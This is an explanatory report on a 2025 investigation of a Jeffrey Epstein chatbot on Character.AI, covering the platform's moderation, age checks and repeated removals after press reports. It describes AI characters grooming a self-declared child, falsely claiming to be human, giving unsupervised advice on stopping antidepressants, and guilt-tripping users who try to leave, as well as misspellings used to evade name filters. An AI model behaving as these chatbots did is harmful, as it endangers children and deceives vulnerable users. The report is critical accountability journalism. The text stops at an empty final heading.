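# The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's 2025 Investigation of the Jeffrey Epstein Chatbot on Character.AI

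## How characters were made and moderated on Character.AI

In October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), a non-profit newsroom in London, reported that Character.AI hosted a chatbot called "Bestie Epstein", modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which flirted with a reporter after she said she was a child. According to TBIJ's newsletter *A Jeffrey Epstein chatbot flirting with children*, the reporter also found chatbots imitating school shooters and extremists, and the company removed the ones she flagged.

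Character.AI was a website and app where users made chatbots, called "characters", by giving them a name, a personality and a backstory. Other users could then chat with them. ABC 17 News listed romantic partners, language tutors and Disney characters, along with a "Therapist" that described itself as licensed despite a disclaimer on the same character that it was not.

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded Character.AI in 2021 after leaving Google, which had reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google hired both men back and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a deal worth $2.7 billion (Nolan, 2025, *A mother suing Google and a chatbot site over her son's suicide*). Karandeep Anand became chief executive in the summer of 2025, a few months before the Bureau's story.

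The service had about 20 million monthly users. More than half were 24 or younger, according to web-traffic estimates cited in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2026). In October 2024 the average user spent over an hour a day there. Fewer than 10 percent of users gave an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a news report on the company's later ban on teenagers' chats. That would be at most 2 million people. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* that after its bankruptcy in 2026, the company put the data of some 21 million users up for sale, including at least 2.1 million minors. Both figures are probably too low, since the company's records would count a 14-year-old who entered an adult's birthday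 as an adult. The minimum age in 2025 was 13, or 16 in Europe.

### Making and publishing a character

Users created a character by filling in one form, with no programming. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026), a study of the platform led from New York University, describes a creation page with two required fields, a name and a greeting. The greeting opened every new conversation, so it set the scene for both the person chatting and the software.

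Everything else was optional. Creators could add a tagline, which appeared beside the name in listings, and a description of up to 500 characters covering traits, history and mannerisms. They could also add more detail in a "definition" of up to 32,000 characters. In the sample that Lee and Joseph collected between July 2024 and January 2025, a third of characters had a description and only 4 percent had a definition.

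The form's contents then went into a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce plausible replies. The creator wrote the character's greeting, and the model generated each of the character's later messages. The training text presumably already included a good deal about any well-known person, so a famous name and a one-line greeting could be much of what the model needed to imitate them.

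The next setting controlled who could see the character. It was "public" by default, so a user who ignored it published the character to everyone. "Unlisted" kept the character out of search but let anyone with the link open it, and "private" restricted it to its creator. Kieserman and colleagues describe no stage at which an employee approved a character before it went live.

Other users could find a public character by searching, following a link, or browsing the selection on the homepage. Its profile page showed the creator's username, the number of messages exchanged with it, and a few AI-written opening lines that users could click to enter the chat.

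### Checking the character and checking the conversation

The company could check the text a user entered when creating a character, or it could filter each message during a chat. Each method misses things the other might catch. A character that presents a school killer as a pleasant, chatty friend may never produce a message that a filter for sexual or self-harm content would block. A character named "Teacher" with a bland greeting would pass any check at creation, but the conversation could still turn sexual later.

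The fullest account of Character.AI's safeguards comes from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. In October 2025 the regulator sent legal notices to four companion-chatbot services, asking how they had protected children between 1 July and 30 September 2025, the quarter just before the Bureau's story. *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which eSafety published in 2026, summarises the answers. The regulator expected truthful replies but ran no technical tests of its own, so what follows about Character.AI's systems is largely the company's own description.

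Character.AI's terms of service and community guidelines set out what users were not allowed to make. They gave the company grounds to remove a character or ban an account, but the breach had to be discovered by other means. In March 2025, for instance, the company told Nolan that several characters imitating a dead teenager broke its terms and that it had removed them. Lawyers for the teenager's mother had found the characters with a simple search of the app. Character.AI told eSafety that it banned or suspended users when its tools detected new child abuse material in a model's output, but not when they detected a reference to such material in what the user had typed.

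A blocklist is a list of words or names that a platform automatically refuses or flags. Character.AI used lists common in the industry as well as its own, and it said it kept adding to its list for characters to stop users from creating the same sort again. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the creation form rejected slurs and profanity. However, they also found a character whose creator had described it as a "pedophile", and it was still up several months after they reported it.

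Names are harder to block than slurs. A blocklist stops only the names and spellings that someone has added, and it may do nothing about characters that existed before the entry was added. Blocking the surname Epstein outright would also affect characters named after other Epsteins, most of whom have no connection with the offender. "Bestie Epstein" used the surname in its plain spelling, so evidently no blocklist entry stopped that character from going up.

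A classifier is a model that scores text for one kind of content, so that the service can block whatever scores above a chosen level. Character.AI told eSafety that it ran classifiers on users' prompts and on the output of every text, image and video model it used, looking for child sexual exploitation, self-harm and pornography. On the adult version, it also used keyword blocklists for prompts. When the system filtered a reply, the user saw a pop-up reminding them of the rules.

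Any cut-off lets some bad messages through and blocks some harmless ones, and users complained about both. In Reddit posts that Kieserman and colleagues gathered, one person wrote that the filter now blocked cuddling and kissing, and others shared screenshots of explicit chats it had let through. The company said it tracked precision (the share of flagged messages that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking messages that the classifier flags). eSafety published neither number and declined to comment on how well any of the four services' tools worked.

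A more basic difficulty with using such filters against a character like "Bestie Epstein" is that romance was ordinary on the platform. Of the 1,468 most popular English-language characters that Kieserman's team examined, 63 percent set up an intimate relationship with the user, as did 51 percent of a random sample of 1,000. A classifier tuned to catch pornography on the adult version was unlikely to block a flirtatious line with nothing explicit in it. Such a line becomes alarming because of whom the character imitates and how old the reader is, and its text may not show either.

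### The under-18 experience and the question of age

Character.AI ran a separate version, the under-18 experience, for accounts registered to minors. It used a different model that the company designed to avoid romantic or suggestive exchanges, as TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore* reported at its launch. Its classifiers filtered a larger share of content on harmful topics than the adult version's did. It also notified users after an hour on the service and gave parents some information about their children's use, though Protect Young Eyes, a group that reviews apps for parents, found that the parental feature offered no meaningful controls.

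The community guidelines, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Community Guidelines*, put the number of user-created characters at "hundreds of millions" and gave teenagers access to only a "narrower set". This restriction matters most for offender characters (characters modelled on real people known for sexual abuse or mass violence). It was the only safeguard that could keep a character away from children without removing it for everybody. It could work only if the company had excluded that character from the teenagers' set, and with so many characters, software must have done most of the sorting.

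Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), from an American non-profit that rates media for families, acknowledged in April 2025 that Character.AI had some guardrails for teenagers but judged the risk to under-18s "Unacceptable". In September, ParentsTogether Action (2025), an advocacy group, logged 98 instances of violence, self-harm or harm to others in test conversations, including suggestions to children that they stage a fake kidnapping or experiment with drugs. The count shows that such replies could get past the filters, but it comes from a group campaigning on the issue and doesn't measure how often an ordinary teenager would have met one.

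These measures protected only children whose accounts showed their real age. eSafety found that none of the four services had robust age assurance (checking, estimating or inferring a user's age) in that quarter. They relied on the age users declared at sign-up, the app stores' age ratings, or both. The app stores offered little extra protection. Apple's age check, for example, applied only when a parent had switched on parental controls. Character.AI did permanently ban or suspend accounts that it found to belong to someone below its minimum age.

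Even a truthful birthday describes the account holder, who may not be the person typing. CNN (2025) reported that Anand used the app with his five-year-old daughter, who liked to tell her favourite characters about her day. This was harmless enough with a parent beside her, but the sign-up question could not reveal that a child was using the account, any more than it could if a twelve-year-old borrowed an older brother's phone.

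Users declared their age at sign-up, before they sent their first message. Nothing that Character.AI reported to the regulator for that quarter would have moved a user from the adult version to the under-18 one for telling a character that she was a child. The company announced plans to infer age from conversations only at the end of October 2025, after the Bureau's story had come out.

### User reports and the people who read them

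Character.AI relied on users to report what its automatic checks missed. It told eSafety that, of the reports it received worldwide in the quarter, it had confirmed 3,164 as breaches of its terms for pornography, 1,527 for child sexual exploitation and abuse, and 642 for self-harm.

These numbers do not count offender characters. A complaint that a character glorified a school shooter would fit none of the three categories, and one about an Epstein character would fit only if the content was sexual or exploitative. The figures therefore cannot show whether users had reported such characters before the Bureau did. User reports are also biased, because people who searched for an offender by name and enjoyed the chat have no reason to complain, and children who lied about their age to get in have an incentive to keep quiet.

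On 30 September 2025, Character.AI had 37 trust and safety staff, the people who write and enforce a platform's content rules. They included 11 contracted moderators, five moderators employed directly, and five engineers who spent at least half their time on safety. The remaining 16 did other trust and safety work. eSafety called this a substantial portion of the company's workforce but a limited number for a service with so many users.

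It was still far more than the other three services had.

| Service | Trust and safety staff | Tools checking users' prompts | Tools checking the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 37 | All models | All text, image and video models |
| Chai | 6.5 | Some models | All models it hosted itself |
| Nomi | 0 | Some models | Some models |
| Chub AI | 0 | Some models, for child sexual exploitation only | None |

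Character.AI was also the only one of the four that directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their prompts. Both Character.AI and Chai said they regularly red-teamed every model in use, meaning that testers tried to provoke harmful replies. Character.AI, which hosted "Bestie Epstein", therefore reported the most safeguards of the four, but some of the other services were very small operations, such as Nomi, which had seven employees.

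A team of 16 moderators could plausibly keep up with complaints. The confirmed reports in the three categories came to 5,333 over 92 days, or about 58 a day, which is fewer than four per moderator. The actual load was heavier, because moderators also had to read the reports they rejected and those about other subjects.

The company told Nolan that its team moderated characters "proactively" as well as in response to reports. It said in the same statement that users created "hundreds of thousands of new Characters" every day, which means at least 200,000. Divided among 16 moderators, that is 12,500 characters each per day, or about 2.3 seconds per character in an eight-hour shift, assuming every moderator worked every day. The company gave the daily total in March 2025, and the staff count is from the end of September, so the daily total may well have changed in between. But it would have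 had to fall roughly a hundredfold for each moderator to have four minutes to look at a character and try a few messages.

Nearly all screening of new characters therefore had to be automatic. If a character's form contained no blocked word and its chats stayed below the classifiers' cut-offs, it was most likely to reach a human moderator through a complaint from someone who had come across it.

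## What the Bureau found in October 2025

Effie Webb, the reporter behind the story, had joined the Bureau that autumn as a technology fellow covering AI. She checked Character.AI regularly because so many people used it, and came across "Bestie Epstein" during one of these checks. Her colleague Lucy Nash described the discovery that December in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's newsletter *Children and chatbots* (2025).

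Wikipedia's entry on the platform, *character.ai*, cites the article as "Character.AI chatbots mimic Jeffrey Epstein and school shooters". It came out on or about 22 October 2025. Nash said it appeared a week before Character.AI's 29 October announcement that it would close open-ended chat to under-18s.

### "Bestie Epstein"

Jeffrey Epstein was an American financier who pleaded guilty in Florida in 2008 to procuring a minor for prostitution. He died in a New York jail in 2019 while awaiting trial on charges of trafficking girls for sex. Several of his accusers described abuse on his private Caribbean island, which was also the character's setting.

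In role-play on Character.AI, the character describes a scene, the user types what they do or say next, and the model continues the story. Webb told Nash that replies came immediately and that the chat "very quickly" became a simulation in which she was on Epstein's island. The character pushed her to say various things and to play someone being exploited. Verma (2025), drawing on the Bureau's story, reported in *Popular AI Chatbot Based On Sex Offender Jeffrey Epstein Lures Kids* that the character also urged her to explore a "secret bunker" and made a sexual reference.

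Webb then told the character that she was a child. According to TBIJ, it complimented her looks, added a winking emoji and guessed that she had some wild stories to tell. "It's my job to know your secrets, right?" it wrote, and urged her to share them.

Nothing in that reply is explicit, and without the name, much of it could pass for banter between friends. But the model was continuing a text that included the character's name, the scene on the island and Webb's statement that she was a child. A system built to protect children could have ended the role-play at that point, or at least dropped the flirting. Instead, the chatbot stayed in character and asked a self-declared child for her secrets, which is also how adults who intend to abuse a child often begin.

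Franz Wild, the Bureau's editor-in-chief, has two children, one a teenager and one slightly younger. He wrote in the newsletter that he worried less about knife crime or ketamine than about a chatbot persuading one of them to do something stupid. He remembered being lonely enough as a teenager to want someone to tell his secrets to. His fear as a parent explains why the Bureau led with a reply that contained no explicit language.

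### The other characters

Webb kept looking and found what Nash called "a host of other harmful bots". They included characters imitating school shooters, far-right extremists and "submissive wives". Some made Islamophobic remarks or promoted dangerous ideologies, and some asked users for personal information.

Asking for personal details is risky on any chat service, because users rarely know who can read what they type. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026), Webb reported that two developers of smaller companion sites told her they could and did read their users' private conversations. One of the two sites falsely told users that their chats were encrypted. This doesn't show who read chats at Character.AI, a much larger company, but a child could hardly have told from a chat window whether a service's staff were reading the conversation.

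Webb tried one character, a "gang simulator", that set up a scenario rather than portraying a person. According to Verma, it offered advice on committing crimes. Instructions that would work outside the story would be more serious than narration of a robbery, which is common in crime fiction. The published accounts don't include enough of the gang simulator's replies to tell which it produced.

The medical characters are easier to judge, since a user might well act on what they wrote. A "doctor" gave guidance on stopping antidepressants without supervision. Stopping these drugs suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms and bring the depression back, so doctors usually lower the dose in stages and monitor the patient. Several characters, including this "doctor" and a "therapist", implied that they were human. The "therapist" was the most insistent, writing, "I am real. I promise. I can prove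 it to you." Some characters claimed medical qualifications, and one suggested meeting in person.

Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) reported a similar result. Testers talked with five therapist characters on Character.AI, and two came to support the user in tapering off antidepressants. Five characters are too few to estimate a rate, but different testers ran this test about three months after the Bureau's story, so the "doctor" was probably not an isolated case.

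The Bureau also found characters imitating three real people who had nothing to do with Epstein:

- Tommy Robinson, a British anti-Islam activist
- Anne Frank, the Jewish diarist who died in a Nazi concentration camp at 15
- Madeleine McCann, a British girl who vanished in Portugal in 2007, aged three

The three characters raise different concerns. Robinson is alive and politically active, so a character could spread views like his or attribute to him things he never said. Frank and McCann were children who came to harm, and the objection to imitating them is mostly about respect for them and their families. A history teacher might even defend a careful Anne Frank character. The Bureau's two newsletters give no example of what any of the three characters wrote to Webb, so it is unclear whether their replies were harmful or whether the Bureau objected only to the imitation.

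Epstein is the only real sexual abuser the Bureau named in these accounts. Newspapers had already found characters based on other abusers. In November 2024, the *Daily Telegraph* found one imitating Jimmy Savile, the British television presenter exposed after his death as a prolific abuser. The newsletters do not name the school shooters, so it is unclear from them whether those characters copied particular killers or an invented type.

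### A former user and two critics

Webb also interviewed a young woman who had become addicted to Character.AI as a teenager and sometimes used it for up to twelve hours a day. Her parents did not know. Twelve hours is extreme even among heavy users. The average Character.AI user spent a little over an hour a day on it in late 2024. The developer of OpenCharacter, a much smaller service of the same kind, told the Bureau that its top 1 percent of users spent three to four hours a day on it.

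Lawyers have heard of cases like hers, though. Meetali Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, brought the first wrongful-death suits against chatbot companies. In the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media on steroids* (2026), she told Webb and James Clayton that people's use can climb to 10, 12 or 16 hours a day at the height of a delusion or obsession. About 250 people had contacted her organisation by then, roughly 80 percent of them men, and their complaints also covered ChatGPT and smaller platforms. People who write to a lawyer about harm are the worst affected, or believe they are, so Jain's cases show how bad heavy use can get but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

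A 2025 survey by the Autonomy Institute, a British research organisation, found that four in five Britons aged 18 to 24 had used an AI companion and that 17 percent had felt dependent on one. These respondents were adults, and feeling dependent could mean using a companion for much less than twelve hours a day. Even so, the former user appears to be an extreme case of a fairly common experience.

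The software may have made it harder for her to leave. Julian De Freitas, a Harvard Business School professor (not Daniel De Freitas, who co-founded Character.AI), examined 1,200 exchanges in which users said goodbye to chatbots on the six most-downloaded companion apps, including Character.AI. In 37.4 percent of cases, the chatbot replied manipulatively by making the user feel guilty, hinting at something they would miss, or implying that they couldn't go. In a follow-up study, such replies raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The 37.4 percent covers all six apps, so Character.AI's own rate may have been higher or lower.

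Verma quoted two campaigners on the findings. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded the children's digital rights charity 5Rights Foundation, called the company's practices "indefensible" and "criminally careless". She used the second phrase to condemn the practices, not to describe settled law. Nash said that a person who sent grooming messages to a child could well be committing a crime, but that responsibility is harder to assign when software writes them.

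Kidron explained her remedy more clearly when she spoke to the Bureau again in June 2026. She wanted chatbots to meet safety rules before they reached users, as toys, cars, food and medicines must. For Character.AI, that could mean testing the service as a whole or testing each character. Testing the service is feasible, but users added so many characters every day that testing each one would have ended the platform in its existing form.

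Character.AI displayed notices that its characters were fictional, but Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British online safety charity, said these were "nowhere near enough". The "therapist" supports his view, because the character can answer a user's doubts whenever they raise them, while the notice is fixed. The company could reply that people come to a role-play site for characters that stay in role, and that an adult chatting to a vampire doesn't want reminders that it isn't real. But someone looking for a therapist wants help, and may be in no state to treat the answers as fiction.

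### How far the evidence reaches

One example is enough to show that a character like "Bestie Epstein" could exist on Character.AI. This one was public, the Bureau described it as easy to find, and Webb quoted a flirtatious reply from it. The investigation doesn't establish how common such characters were, because Webb chose which ones to try and was looking for harmful ones, as an investigative reporter should. The newsletters don't give the number she opened, so we can't work out what share were harmful.

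Language models tend to follow the user's lead, so a tester who keeps steering towards a dark subject will usually get there. Webb says the character pushed the conversation in that direction, but the newsletters quote its replies without the messages she typed before them, so readers cannot check this. Nobody could rerun the conversation after the company removed the character. Even before then, the same message might have drawn a milder reply on another day, because these models generate text partly at random.

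The best-known number in the story is the count of chats. Wikipedia's entry, citing the Bureau's article, gives "nearly 3,000", as does Verma. Nolan (2025) gives "more than 3,000" in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. "Nearly 3,000" is better supported because Wikipedia's editors took it from the Bureau's article, but the difference is trivial.

The Bureau's figure of 3,000 probably came from the message counter on the character's profile page, which would make it a count of messages, not conversations. At 30 messages each, that would be 100 conversations, some of them Webb's own. Even if there were 3,000 conversations, one person could have started several of them. Either way, the audience was small for a service with 20 million monthly users.

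The count also gives no information about users' ages. There is no particular reason to think that the chatbot's audience matched the site as a whole, where fewer than 10 percent of users gave an age under 18. A joke about Epstein might appeal mostly to adults who followed the news, or mostly to teenagers who liked to shock each other. If the audience did match, fewer than 300 of the 3,000 chats would have involved a declared minor.

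There is better evidence that children used the site at all. Verma cited figures from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, showing that 4 percent of British children aged 8 to 14 had visited Character.AI within a month. The UK has between five and six million children of those ages, so 4 percent is at least 200,000. All of them were below the company's minimum age for Europe. The figures count only visits, so they don't show how many of these children chatted with a character, or whether any chatted with an offender character.

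Nolan described Webb as an adult who told the character that she was a child. Neither Wild nor Nash mentioned whether she had signed up with an adult's birthday or a minor's. If she used an adult's, the conversation tested whether the service reacted when a user said she was a child, and it evidently didn't. The failure would be much more serious if she had registered as a minor, because "Bestie Epstein" would also have been in the narrower set of characters open to teenagers, and the model designed to avoid romance with them would have flirted with a user registered as one.

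It seems more likely that Webb used an adult account, since a reporter who got that reply on a child's account would have had every reason to say so near the top of the story. If Webb did use an adult account, the company could fairly object that Webb never tested the under-18 experience. But a child who lied about her age would have seen what Webb saw, and Wild wrote that it is very easy to pretend not to be a child.

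### Two larger tests

Campaigners had already tested Character.AI using accounts registered to children. For *Darling, Please Come Back Soon*, published in September 2025, ParentsTogether Action worked with Heat Initiative, an American organisation that presses technology companies on child safety. Adult testers posing as children spent 50 hours talking to 50 characters and logged 669 harmful interactions, about one every four and a half minutes.

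| Kind of harm | Interactions logged |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence, self-harm and harm to others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The under-18 experience should have made the largest category rare. Character.AI had introduced its separate model for teenagers nine months earlier, and these accounts should have been using it. The test therefore rebuts the objection that a child who entered their real birthday would have been protected, and it is stronger evidence on that point than Webb's conversation.

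The study has weaknesses besides coming from campaigners. The testers were adults imitating children, and they decided what counted as harmful. The worst grooming is fairly easy to recognize, but "emotional manipulation" could cover anything from a threat to a character writing that it missed the user. Dozens of the 669 entries could come from one long conversation, so the total doesn't show how many of the 50 characters were safe. But even if half the entries were harmless, the testers would still have met a harmful one every nine minutes on average.

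Yiluo Wei, Peixian Zhang and Gareth Tyson tested 16 popular AI character platforms with a benchmark instead of questions chosen by an individual tester. Their paper for the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, used 5,000 questions covering 16 categories of risk. On average, 65.1 percent of the platforms' responses were unsafe, compared with 17.7 percent for the baseline models.

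The benchmark questions are meant to draw out bad answers, so ordinary chats go wrong far less than 65.1 percent of the time. The baseline models also gave some unsafe answers, but they failed the same test far less often, so the character platforms were evidently much worse than they had to be. The figure is an average over 16 platforms and shouldn't be read as Character.AI's own score. The benchmark also measured responses to risky questions, while Webb and the ParentsTogether testers were interested in how a character treats a child over a whole conversation.

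Wei and colleagues found that safety varied widely between characters and correlated with features such as a character's personality and demographics. They trained a model to identify the less safe characters from such features, and it reached an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, where 1 is perfect. If both were 0.81, about one in five of the characters the model flagged would be harmless, and it would miss about one in five of the unsafe ones. That is too inaccurate for automatic bans, but it could be good enough to decide which new characters a moderator should review first.

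## Removals after outside reports, 2024 to 2026

Character.AI removed the characters that Webb had flagged. A spokesperson told the Bureau that the company invested "tremendous resources" in its safety program, and mentioned its self-harm resources and features for minors. In the part of the reply that the Bureau published, the spokesperson did not explain how "Bestie Epstein" had got onto the site or promise to look for similar characters. The Bureau's newsletters don't mention such a search either, and they don't list the characters Webb flagged, so it is unclear whether the Anne Frank character, for example, was also removed.

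Wild took some comfort from the removals, writing that no other vulnerable person could now encounter "Bestie Epstein" and "his ilk". "Bestie Epstein" was gone, but less than four months later the newspaper *Metro* found about 20 Epstein characters on the site.

### The other cases

The company had removed Epstein characters before. In October 2024, the San Francisco news site Gazetteer SF found some, along with characters imitating the film producer Harvey Weinstein and simulations of the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting. *Chatbot service Character.ai takes down school shooting, ‘Diddy party’ simulators* also describes role-plays set at the parties of Sean Combs, the musician known as Diddy, whom many people had accused of sexual abuse. In one of these, the chatbot continued its advances after the tester claimed to be underage. The Bureau reported much the same behavior from "Bestie Epstein"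 a year later.

That same week, Drew Crecente got a Google alert about a new web page with his daughter's name on it. Jennifer Crecente's ex-boyfriend had murdered her in 2006, when she was 18. The page was a Character.AI profile with her yearbook photograph, according to The Washington Post's *His daughter was murdered. Then she reappeared as an AI chatbot* (2024). The profile presented her as a video game journalist, possibly because software had confused her with her uncle.

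At the end of the month, the *Daily Telegraph* found characters imitating two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey. Russell took her own life at 14 after viewing suicide material online, and two teenagers murdered Ghey, who was 16, in 2023. Carroll (2024) reported in *'A gut punch'* that users had also made a chatbot of Ghey's mother, who is alive.

Futurism published *A Google-Backed AI Startup Is Hosting Chatbots Modeled After Real-Life School Shooters* in December 2024. In March 2025, Harrison Dupré's *Google-Backed Chatbot Platform Caught Hosting AI Impersonations of 14-Year-Old User* reported on characters imitating Sewell Setzer III, who had died by suicide after long, intimate chats on the site. His mother, Megan Garcia, was already suing the company over his death.

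More reports about chatbots followed the Bureau's story. RadarOnline's *Jeffrey Epstein — How Internet is Being Filled With Vile Chatbots* (2026) repeated what *Metro* had found. In March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested whether chatbots would help users plan attacks. CNN also found school-shooter characters on Character.AI, and Futurism searched for more. That month Futurism also found role-plays set on Epstein's island and a character imitating Ghislaine Maxwell, whom a jury convicted of helping Epstein abuse girls. Barrientos's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* describes the role-plays.

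| Date | Who found them | Characters | What the company removed | What it said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Gazetteer SF | Epstein, Weinstein, "Diddy party", Sandy Hook | These and some others | It moderates "proactively" and after user reports |
| Oct 2024 | Drew Crecente | His daughter Jennifer | The character | It has rules against impersonation |
| Oct 2024 | *Daily Telegraph* | Molly Russell, Brianna Ghey, Ghey's mother | All of them | It regularly expands its blocklists |
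| Dec 2024 | Futurism | School shooters and their victims | At first, only those flagged | Nothing until January |
| Mar 2025 | Garcia's lawyers, Harrison Dupré | Sewell Setzer, at least four | Those flagged | It is adding to its blocklist |
| Oct 2025 | TBIJ | Epstein, school shooters, extremists and others | Those flagged | It invests "tremendous resources" |
| Feb 2026 | *Metro* | Epstein, about 20 | It promised to remove those *Metro* shared | Users create hundreds of thousands a day |
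| Mar 2026 | CNN, Futurism | School shooters and other killers | Not reported | Chats are fictional and carry disclaimers |
| Mar 2026 | Futurism | Epstein's island, Maxwell | Not reported | No reply |

### How far the removals went

Futurism's December 2024 story comes closest to testing whether Character.AI looked beyond the links it was emailed. One user had over 20 public characters, nearly all based on young murderers, including five that imitated Adam Lanza, the Sandy Hook killer. Futurism flagged three of the five, plus a few characters from elsewhere on the site. Character.AI didn't reply, but it deactivated the three Lanza characters. It didn't suspend the account, and it left up the other two Lanza characters and the user's other murderer characters, all of which were visible on the user's profile.

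Character.AI went further in January 2025, when it told Forbes that it had removed the characters in Futurism's story and was narrowing what minors could see on subjects such as crime and violence (*Character.AI Faces Scrutiny Over School Shooter Chatbots*, 2025). In February, Futurism's *Character.AI Says It’s Made Huge Changes to Protect Underage Users* (2025) reported that many shooter characters were still active and that Character.AI had emailed an account registered to a 14-year-old to recommend one. Minors' accounts could also access the Setzer characters that March. The company evidently didn't sort characters for teenagers reliably in early 2025, so we can't assume that it kept "Bestie Epstein" out of the set teenagers could use in October.

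Some of these characters had far more chats than "Bestie Epstein," which had about 3,000. One Lanza character had over 27,000. A character imitating Eric Harris, one of the two Columbine killers, had more than 157,400, and Character.AI recommended it on its homepage to Futurism's test account, which was also registered to a 14-year-old. The Daily Dot (2024) reported that the Jennifer Crecente character had received only 69 messages when the company took it down.

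### Why the characters kept appearing

Deleting a character removes only its page. The model can still imitate Epstein, and anyone can use the creation form to remake the character in a few minutes. Banning the creator doesn't help much either, because other users can make similar characters, just as four different users made the four Setzer characters.

Some of the characters may never have been removed. The reports rarely give creation dates, so the 20 Epstein characters *Metro* reported could already have been online in October 2025. If so, the company failed to find them after the Bureau's story. If users made them later, the company's blocklist did not stop them.

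The chatbots *Metro* found included "Jeffrey Epste1n", "Jeffrey Epsten" and "Dad Jeffrey Êpstein". Their creators had probably run into a name filter, or expected one. A filter that blocks only the exact string "Epstein" would miss all three. Software can catch "Epste1n" and "Êpstein" by converting look-alike digits to letters and stripping accents. Catching "Epsten" requires a looser rule, such as blocking any name that differs from a listed name by at most one added, dropped or changed letter. A rule that allowed two such differences would also block "Einstein".

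Requiring the first name as well would spare Einstein and most other people called Epstein. It would also let "Bestie Epstein" through.

Some creators left the name out of the title. Futurism found simulations of real massacres called "Texas School" or "Connecticut School", which listed real victims' names once the chat opened. Newly famous names are also a problem. In December 2024, police arrested Luigi Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive. Within two weeks of the killing, users had made characters imitating Mangione. Futurism's *People Are Making AI Versions of Luigi Mangione* (2024) found that Character.AI had disabled some but left many active.

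Altered spellings don't explain most of the finds, however. A month after *Metro*'s report, there was a character called simply "Jeffrey Epstein" and an "Epstein Island RPG" with 7,000 interactions. The characters based on killers that Futurism found in March 2026 also used the killers' real names and photographs.

Blocking every notorious name could also remove characters with a legitimate purpose, since a name doesn't show what a character is for. A history teacher might want pupils to question a Nazi official. "Epstein Island Adventure", which put well-known politicians on the island with Maxwell, might have been meant as satire. The creator's own description isn't a reliable guide either. The creator of the five Lanza characters claimed they were for "educational and historical purposes", but one showed Lanza playing a dance game in an arcade, and another cast the person chatting as his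 babysitter.

The terms of service banned impersonating "any person or entity", but the company plainly didn't apply the rule as written. Gazetteer SF pointed out that users could chat with versions of Donald Trump or Nicki Minaj, and Lee and Joseph counted 2.2 billion interactions with characters emulating real people. Enforcing the ban literally would have removed a popular part of the service, so moderators had to decide which real people were off limits, and for what purposes.

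### The company's defence

Deniz Demir, Character.AI's head of trust and safety, made the same points to *Metro* that the company had made to Nolan in March 2025, citing the number of new characters each day, proactive moderation and growing blocklists. The company had described its blocklists to Carroll in almost the same words in October 2024.

Some of this is credible. Reporters see only the characters that get through, and nobody outside the company knows how many Epstein characters its filters stopped. Gazetteer SF couldn't find a character based on Elliot Rodger, who killed six people in California in 2014. It also found no character named simply Adolf Hitler, only an "Adolf_Hitler1488" whose replies the service filtered almost entirely. The company was probably blocking some names. But Futurism found a Rodger character two months later, and Rodger characters again in March 2026.

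The number of characters is a weaker defence than it sounds, because the company didn't need to read every one. In Lee and Joseph's sample, 1.6 percent of characters, or about 48,000, accounted for over 80 percent of all interactions. The 16 moderators that Character.AI had in September 2025 could have checked those 48,000 in about five weeks of full-time work, spending four minutes on each. The whole site had more characters than the sample, so the job would have been bigger, but they could have spread it over a year. The Harris character, with 157,400 chats, might well have been among those they checked.

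New characters would need a different check. The company could keep a list of notorious offenders and make any new character with a matching name private until a moderator had reviewed it. This would also deal with the history teacher, since a person would make the decision. Gazetteer SF found at least 16 Lanzas and 20 versions of Salvador Ramos, the Uvalde school shooter, on a site with an estimated 18 million characters. Suppose the list had 500 names with 18 characters each, which is a high estimate because few offenders are as notorious as those two. That makes 9,000 characters, or one in 2,000. At the same rate, 200,000 new characters a day would include about 100 matches, or six per moderator. The number could be higher, because searches miss some characters and the list would also flag harmless namesakes, but moderators could still manage several times as many.

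The repeated finds are the best evidence against Demir's account. Garcia's lawyers found the Setzer characters with a simple search five months after she sued, though the company had perhaps more reason to watch for that name than any other. In March 2026, a quick keyword search still turned up Lanza, Harris and his accomplice Dylan Klebold, whose characters Futurism had reported fifteen months earlier. One account had 24 characters based on real killers. Character.AI's staff could have run the same searches, so either they didn't do so regularly or they left up what they found.

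In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) called the company's approach to safety "deeply reactive". That seems right for characters of this kind. Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, made a similar complaint to The Washington Post in 2024, saying it was wrong for a company to ban something and then host it until someone it had hurt complained. Drew Crecente demanded that the company block any new character based on his daughter, which would at least have spared him from watching for new ones.

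According to *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence*, the company gave CNN a different answer, saying that its service had "prominent disclaimers" and that the conversations were fictional. Neither point addresses the complaint that the site offered a Klebold chatbot as a romantic partner who "loves" cuddling.

### The objection from survivors

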